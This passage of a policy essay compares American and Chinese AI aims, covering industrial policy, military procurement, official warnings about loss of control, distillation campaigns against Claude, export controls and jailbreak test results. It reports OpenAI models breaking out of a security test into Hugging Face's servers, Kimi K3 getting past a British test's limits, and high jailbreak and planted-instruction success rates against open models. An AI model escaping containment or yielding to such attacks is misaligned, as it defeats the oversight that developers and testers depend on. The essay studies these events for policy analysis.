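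Beijing also uses financial incentives to influence companies. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management, writing for DigiChina, describes a proposed 20 percent price advantage for domestic goods in government purchasing, and energy subsidies that have reportedly halved power costs at some data centers using Chinese chips. He says the state gets companies to adjust by making Chinese hardware the cheaper choice, without telling them which models to build.

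### What the companies want

Some Chinese executives describe their aims much as American ones do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he wants to build AGI. Jamestown reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Brookings treats these two as exceptions in an industry that talks more about phones, robots and cheap models.

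By late 2026 more Chinese developers were discussing AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea." In the post, jacquesthibs describes an impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Wu's statement doesn't fit that impression, though he also had a commercial interest in promoting cloud computing.

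The same caution applies in the United States. Costigan notes that Sam Altman described AGI in February as "a near-term thing", and that Dario Amodei predicted something equivalent within 12 to 24 months. Both run companies that need enormous investment, which such predictions help attract. But the hundreds of billions of dollars their companies have committed suggest that they also believe what they say.

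Researchers and executives at DeepSeek may therefore have more in common with their counterparts at OpenAI than with officials in their own industry ministry. But a company's aims still matter to its government's. Even if DeepSeek built AGI because Liang found it interesting, the CCP could take control of it. An American president might also try to take over OpenAI's AGI, but would face more legal obstacles.

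Chinese companies tend to release their best models as open weights, which is some evidence against a national bid for dominance. A government that thought its leading model would soon give it decisive power would be foolish to let Americans download it. But the releases may only reflect the companies' weaker position, since a developer that is behind gains customers and goodwill by giving its work away. Chorzempa notes that China's plan leaves companies such as Alibaba free to release their models less openly.

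### What the armed forces buy

Chan gives military AI only one sentence in the main part of his account of China's aims, saying that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defense and offense. That is a large omission, because the PLA has been explicit about its aims. Its strategists expect "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps find targets, direct drones and advise commanders, and the party's 2022 congress called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces.

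The PLA buys commercial models for this work. In October 2025 Reuters reported that it had found a dozen PLA tenders that year mentioning DeepSeek and one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model to drive itself on support missions. Tenders show what a military office wants to buy, but they don't establish that the product works or reaches a combat unit.

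They also show very little about the developer's intentions. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the PLA can use them whether or not the company approves. Researchers linked to the PLA had earlier adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, for military intelligence, which did not prove that Meta wanted to help the Chinese army.

The American record is longer and easier to follow because Congress has to approve the money. Since 2017, the Pentagon's Project Maven has used AI to identify objects in drone video. In 2023, the Pentagon began the Replicator program, which aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. In 2025, it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, and requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026.

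The Pentagon is now creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (DefenseScoop, December 2026), a November 30 memo sets a target of October 1, 2027 for the command to start work. When an armed force creates a separate command for something, it usually expects to use it on a large scale for a long time.

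The PLA publishes no budget similar to the American one, so comparing the two programs by what outsiders can see would make the United States look more aggressive than it may be. The same cheap autonomous drones could help China land troops on Taiwan or help the United States and Taiwan sink the ships carrying those troops. A buyer of such drones is preparing for a war over Taiwan, but the purchase alone doesn't show who would start it.

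Armed forces and companies can also disagree. Anthropic wants the United States to lead in AI, but it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, two uses the military wanted to keep open. Early in 2026, after that refusal, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Chinese companies may have similar disagreements with the PLA, but they would find it much harder to voice them publicly.

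### What leaders say about catastrophe

On November 16, 2026, the day Washington issued its rule on remote access to chips, the CCP's theory journal *Qiushi* published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It said that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from people's expectations and could even threaten human survival.

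According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as only the journal's view, and some Chinese readers take the term for "explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. But *Qiushi* repeated the warning in a shorter article on its website on November 27, eight days after Xi met Trump, so its editors evidently didn't consider it a mistake.

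The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, which calls for monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to prevent the danger, but not for slowing AI development. It says governments should leave industry "reasonable" room to experiment. It also condemns one-sided export controls and blames rivalry for stalling cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. It suggests that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings and disaster relief, which would do little to keep a frontier model under control.

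China's government had been moving toward this language for two years. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces it to a safety framework of September 2024, which left open the possibility that AI could copy itself, gather resources and compete with people for control. A revised version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants an international agreement to stop superintelligence, so it has a reason to collect encouraging quotations, but Xi did say this in public.

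Some of China's concern about AI safety now appears in its regulations. Guidelines from May 2026 require Chinese developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and give users the final say over an agent's decisions. These requirements are better evidence of concern than speeches are, because companies have to spend money to meet them. However, they cover agents already on sale and don't limit how capable a model developers may build.

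Talk of catastrophe can also serve other aims. An essay from CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the assessment of AI risk as "strategic gamesmanship" on all sides. It argues that American warnings about frontier models make Silicon Valley's companies look indispensable. It is also notably frank, for a Chinese institution, about its own government, arguing that China's description of safety as a global public good supports its demand for a larger role in setting the rules.

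In July, *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary after OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Who Should Take the Blame for a Possible Loss of Control of AI?* (Zhong Yan, 2026) accepted that the risk of losing control was real and faulted American policy for putting the market ahead of safety. Chinese developers evidently have the same problem controlling their models, since in August the Chinese model Kimi K3 got past the limits of a British government test, according to The Straits Times.

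At least one Chinese scientist, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has gone further in print. In an interview carried in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he argues for taking superintelligence slowly. The party's main newspaper conducted the interview, so officials tolerate the opinion, but they haven't adopted it.

President Trump addressed the same subject in Shenzhen on November 19. He called superintelligence "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He then said that the United States would not allow regulation to stifle it. Reports differ on what kind of regulation he opposed. IANS reported that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", which would include American laws. According to Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay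 zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), he opposed "globalist" regulation, which would leave Congress free to act.

Trump didn't reject all cooperation. The next day he said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the understanding about military decisions. Trump seems willing to make limited arrangements with Xi but not to accept rules that an international body could apply to American companies.

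Xi also spent much of the summit promoting AI, calling it one of the engines of growth and urging the region's economies to use it more widely. The two leaders differ more over who should write the rules for AI than over whether it should advance, and neither has proposed a limit on his own country's developers.

### How a Chinese planner could read the American record

An official in Beijing has some grounds for seeing the United States as hostile. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou Li, 2026), an essay that a Shanghai news site carried in September, describes the United States as treating AI as a tool of national security. It cites the $500 billion Stargate data center project, which it describes as an attempt to consolidate the American lead, and foreign reports that American forces used generative AI to choose targets in operations against Iran. It also mentions the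 US government's talks with leading AI companies about placing roughly 5 percent of their shares in a vehicle chosen by the government.

In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-scale program to reach AGI. The Pentagon designed Replicator with China in mind. Trump refers to dominance in his own plan and refuses to accept global rules. A cautious planner could reasonably conclude from this that Washington wants a permanent lead and would use it.

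China's security services describe American models as a threat, much as Americans describe Chinese ones. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reported. He had some reason to worry, since a model that can find flaws in Firefox can presumably find them in the software that runs a Chinese power grid.

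The same evidence also has less threatening explanations. Congress never created the AGI program its commission wanted. Most of the data centers belong to companies seeking profit, and American politicians also use the word "dominance" about energy and sport. Replicator could be meant to deter an invasion of Taiwan. Even Zhou notes that the Pentagon was quarreling with Anthropic, and sees a deep conflict inside the US government over who should control AI. Such a conflict would make it less likely that the government is carrying out a single master plan.

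Americans reading Chinese documents also have to decide whether the language reflects politics or strategy. If they assume that Washington's language reflects politics and Beijing's reflects strategy, they are judging intent before looking at the evidence.

### Adoption, armies and dominance

The record gives a fairly clear picture of several aims, though they belong to different people.

| | China | United States |
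|---|---|---|
| **Government** | Growth through wide use of AI, independence from foreign chips, party control, a larger say in global rules | A lasting technological lead, exports of American AI, few limits on developers |
| **Leading AI companies** | Some seek AGI openly. Most compete on price, efficiency and reach | Several seek AGI or superintelligence openly, while competing for customers and capital |
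| **Armed forces** | Autonomous weapons and faster decisions, with a war over Taiwan in mind | Autonomous weapons and faster decisions, largely to offset China's numbers |

Both governments want to be stronger in AI than they are now, and their armed forces are preparing to fight each other. That is enough to justify some precautions on each side. To say that either government seeks dominance is a stronger claim, because dominance means the power to dictate to other countries and keep them from recovering.

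China's adoption targets are almost no help in judging that claim. A government that only wanted richer factories would set them, and so would one that hoped a stronger economy would let it dominate. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 percent chance that Beijing is seeking a decisive lead in AGI. If the targets are equally likely whether or not it is, the estimate stays at 30 percent, however many pages the State Council writes. The limits on H200 imports are different. If a Beijing that was racing would be 20 percent likely to impose them, and one that wasn't would be 60 percent likely, the estimate falls:

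(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.125

The analyst would now put the chance at about 13 percent. The probabilities are invented, and someone who thinks Beijing was relying on rented chips would choose numbers closer together.

Military purchases make it likely that the PLA would use advanced AI in a war over Taiwan. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi urged Washington to act correctly on Taiwan to avoid a serious shock to relations, shortly after asking for cooperation on AI risk. Americans can fear what Chinese AI would do in the Taiwan Strait without believing that Beijing plans to rule the world. Chinese officials who object to American drones near their coast need not see every Microsoft data center as a weapon.

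The evidence for Jamestown's reading would be much stronger if Beijing set a date for AGI, gathered most of the country's best chips in one state-directed laboratory, or told its leading companies to stop publishing weights, since each of these steps would be hard to explain as a plan for better factories. A planner in Beijing could look for similar changes in Washington, such as government control of a leading laboratory or orders to keep its best models for military use.

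## Restricting models: by their abilities or by who uses them

A Chinese laboratory that can't get enough chips to train a frontier model can try to get someone else's model. Governments and AI companies have tried to prevent this with the same two tests they use for chips, what the technology can do and who would use it, but both tests work less well on models.

### Why models are harder to hold back than chips

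A trained model is a file, so someone can send a copy and keep the original. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, for example, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At two bytes each, they take up 640 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Sending the file over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about 85 minutes.

Most users never need the file, because they can send questions to a model over the internet. Chinese companies have also rented chips over the internet, but renting thousands of chips requires a contract with a data center, whereas opening an account with an AI company may take only an email address and a payment card.

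A competitor can also learn from a model's answers. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers, and trains a weaker "student" model to respond in the same way. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission.

Collecting answers from a teacher model can be cheap. Assuming an average answer of 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and a price of $25 per million tokens, a laboratory would pay about $1.5 million for 29 million answers. The teacher's developer would have spent far more to create the abilities those answers show.

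| Restriction | What it tests | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 control on model weights | Ability, estimated from training compute | Left out published weights |
| Limited release of Claude Mythos Preview | Ability first, then the user's identity | Other developers can build similar models |
| Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers | Identity of the user | Fake accounts and resellers |
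| Proposed ban on Chinese models in US federal work | Identity of the developer | Nationality is a poor guide to safety |
| Proposed sanctions for distillation | Conduct | They come after the copying |

### Limits based on ability

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained the first American export control written for model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would take 30,000 H200s about 97 days at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed. The rule left out published weights, because they cannot be recalled, and closed models weaker than the best open one. The license requirement also depended on who received the weights, since companies based in the United States and certain allied countries were exempt. Washington never enforced the control and has since removed it.

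Training compute is only a rough guide to a model's ability. Developers learn to do more with the same number of operations, and a distilled model can pick up skills that another company used its own compute to develop. A fixed threshold would therefore have missed a growing number of capable models.

Anthropic used a more direct test in April 2026, when it limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's cyber abilities. Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these partners used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. After deciding that the model was too dangerous for general release, Anthropic still had to judge which organizations to trust with it. It has since widened access, and in August it announced plans to expand its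 Cyber Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, which also made the model sound impressive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cybersecurity tests. But Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has no model to sell, found that both models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen since it began testing. If the two were about equal, the skeptics' comparison may be better evidence that one company can achieve little by holding back than that Anthropic exaggerated.

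Within months, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts in one test, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic's restriction gave defenders a head start but didn't keep this kind of ability from spreading.

### Limits based on identity

Anthropic's September 2025 ban covers customers that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by Chinese companies. A Singapore company with a 60 percent owner in Shenzhen can't use Claude, even to write advertisements. A company with a 40 percent Chinese owner can use it, although that owner might still control the company. Like the headquarters test for chips, the ban is based on the assumption that the Chinese government can compel the parent company and that the parent can compel its subsidiary.

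American politicians have also proposed restricting imported models according to who developed them. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The concern is that a developer might have trained its model to write insecure code or favor Beijing's version of events.

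A ban of that kind is hard to apply, since an American company can download a Chinese model, retrain it and sell it under another name. Officials would have to decide how much retraining makes a model American. They could instead require every model used in a power station to pass the same security tests, whatever its origin. But testers may not find a weakness that a developer has hidden, and this is the best argument for looking at who the developer is.

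### The accusations of 2026

American companies and agencies made increasingly detailed accusations of distillation in 2026. In February, OpenAI told members of the House China committee that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models," according to Defense One (2026). The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held nearly 29 million more exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026).

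By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gives exchange totals for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
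| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | | |

DeepSeek's total is about a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was more than half of Alibaba's. The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping dates, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

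These figures show how much the companies took from Claude, not how much their models improved. They also combine different activities. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as its Kimi model's. One of those customers, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the PLA, was analyzing surveillance camera footage. If that is right, Claude helped a likely PLA user who hadn't asked to use Claude, despite Anthropic's ownership rule.

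Outsiders can't check Anthropic's records of who used Claude. The company also has a commercial reason to make the accusations. And because it supports chip controls, it has a reason to say that distillation explains much of China's progress, which would otherwise suggest that the controls are failing.

Others have since made similar accusations. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu and describes distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own data. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had declined to confirm that Moonshot distilled OpenAI's models for Kimi K3 (The Next Web, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi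 K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). But at the end of September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The advisory makes a more cautious claim about the Chinese government, that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness." A government can know about copying without ordering it, so the campaigns are stronger evidence of the companies' aims than of Beijing's.

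### China's reply

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations after American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, it says the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and points out that Chinese models have appeared very soon after American ones. It adds that many American companies have distilled Chinese models.

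A short interval between the release of an American model and a rival model is weak evidence that the rival's developer did not distill the American one. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A developer could also distill an older American model and add its own improvements.

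The charge of a double standard is partly right. Training on another model's outputs is common, but it matters whether the model's developer permits it. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 under a license that lets others use it freely, while Anthropic's terms forbid what it says the Chinese companies did. But American developers have a poor record on permission themselves. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

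The Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder." Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime too, saying the company had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

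### Washington's response

In an April 23, 2026 memo to federal agencies, White House science office director Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He promised to share intelligence with American AI companies and look for ways to hold the groups accountable, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. The memo stated policy and created no penalties.

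Congress has considered a tougher approach. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the day before the memo, would require the government to assess these campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorize sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

The bill would penalize companies for their conduct, so it could distinguish between some companies that an ownership test treats alike. In 2023, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Anthropic's ownership rule treats ByteDance the same as Alibaba. A sanctions law that spared companies like ByteDance would give the others a reason to stop distilling. But by the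 time officials had proved a case, the offending company would already have its new model and might have published it.

### Why identity checks are weak against distillation

The ownership ban stopped the accused companies from buying access to Claude openly, but it had already failed to keep them out. Anthropic describes resellers that run large networks of accounts under false names and replace any account it closes. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests from AI laboratories with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic says that most of the accounts in one Moonshot network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. A laboratory can also buy saved conversations with a model without ever contacting its American developer.

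Stricter checks would catch more of these accounts, but they would also affect honest customers. Suppose an AI company has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its check catches 90 percent of the distillers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else:

distillers flagged = 0.9 × 25,000 = 22,500

honest accounts flagged = 0.01 × 9,975,000 = 99,750

Fewer than one in five of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers. At its peak, Alibaba got nearly 3 million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. At that rate, the 2,500 distiller accounts that escaped detection would still produce more than 2 million exchanges a day.

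In the September advisory, the agencies suggest that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. This is troubling because, in the example above, most people receiving the worse answers would be honest customers with no way to find out. In Senate testimony that April, Helen Toner described the broader problem as a trade-off between preventing misuse and giving customers easy access (Toner (2026)).

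Watching what accounts do works better than asking who owns them. Tens of thousands of similar requests for help with data analysis look suspicious when they come from coordinated accounts, even if each request looks innocent by itself. Anthropic also has Claude summarize its reasoning, which makes the answers less useful for training, and asks for proof of identity when an account behaves suspiciously.

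Protecting particular abilities can help too. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and switched to models with weaker safeguards, including one from another American company. Zhipu's switch is a reason for American developers to adopt a common standard for safeguards, although Uren (2026) doubts in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that the United States can defeat the distillation trade as a whole.

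### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the access that distillers work hard to get. The developer also loses control over who uses the model, so the intentions of anyone who downloads it begin to matter. A hospital or a criminal gang can run a copy, and the developer may never learn about either.

Suppose 100,000 people download a model and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it for a serious attack. The chance that at least one of them does is:

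1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 = 0.63

If the developer had given the model to only 50 partners, each with the same chance of misusing it, the figure would be 0.05 percent. These odds are invented, and most attempted attacks would probably fail. But the developer's good intentions don't change the 63 percent, and its nationality matters only if it affects how carefully the developer decides what to publish.

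Zhipu did take some care with GLM-5.3. It trained the model specifically to find software vulnerabilities and offered it first to selected security partners in August 2026, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu published the weights after two weeks of evaluation. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

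Zhipu also said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work. Someone running a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring and retrain the model to refuse less. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's model with its own in this test, so an independent replication would be useful.

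### What the safety tests compare

The best-known government comparison is the September 2025 one that Anthropic cites, in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The 94 percent compliance rate was for DeepSeek's most secure model under a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around safeguards. The rate for the American models was 8 percent. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to distract them from their task.

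CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to announce that "American AI dominates," which is a reason to look for tests by others. *Security Stress Test*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, examined the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every harmful request that testers made directly, but attackers with little skill got around its safeguards 98 to 100 percent of the time. A public jailbreak written for its predecessor still worked without changes.

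A second objection is that CAISI may not have compared like with like. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloadable weights on its own machines instead of using the company's online service. That service might have filters that the weights lack. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, two of the American models in the test, so CAISI presumably had to use those companies' services. The objection matters for judging how carefully DeepSeek runs its business, but much less for judging what a criminal could do with the downloaded weights, which wouldn't include any such filters. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which was also in the test, makes a fairer comparison because anyone can download it.

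Newer results on Kimi raise a different problem. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with leading American models:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
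| Full control of the target software, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |

The American models look far more dangerous in these results, but the testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get these models with the safeguards on. Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so a criminal might get more help from the weaker model. The testers note that the simulated network had no active defenders and they based Kimi's overall score on a single set of tasks.

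Chinese models also differ from one another. CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, although it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did. A rule based on the developer's country would ignore that difference. CAISI adds that users who run any open-weight model themselves, including an American one, can get around its safeguards.

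### The case for openness

Defenders of open-weight models argue that warnings overstate the danger. In October 2026, AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release, Blanco reports. That counts against predictions of immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about the longer term, because attackers rarely announce which model they used, and developers have no records of models run on a user's own computer.

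Open models also help defenders, as Fasano and colleagues accept. A small hospital that Anthropic hasn't chosen as a partner can use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in its own systems without sending details of them to another company. Outside researchers can also examine an open model closely, while anyone studying a closed one depends on the access its developer allows.

Price also matters. GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as the American models it rivaled, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). China's commerce ministry says nearly 200 American startups asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also defended these models, though his company sells the chips that many of their users need.

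Users of an open model don't have to worry that its developer will change it, raise the price or cut them off. The US military wants similar protection. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that in June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum requiring AI companies to get the government's approval before disabling systems that American forces depend on. A business in Brazil, which can't issue such an order, can get this kind of protection by downloading an open model.

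These benefits are largest for models that add little to what attackers can already do, which is probably true of most open-weight models. For the few that add a lot, a limit is effective only before publication, while the developer still has the only copy. A ban on Chinese models in American federal offices would not keep them from a hacker in another country. Zhipu chose to wait two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3. Beijing could order a Chinese developer to wait longer, but Washington could only threaten sanctions or try to persuade it.
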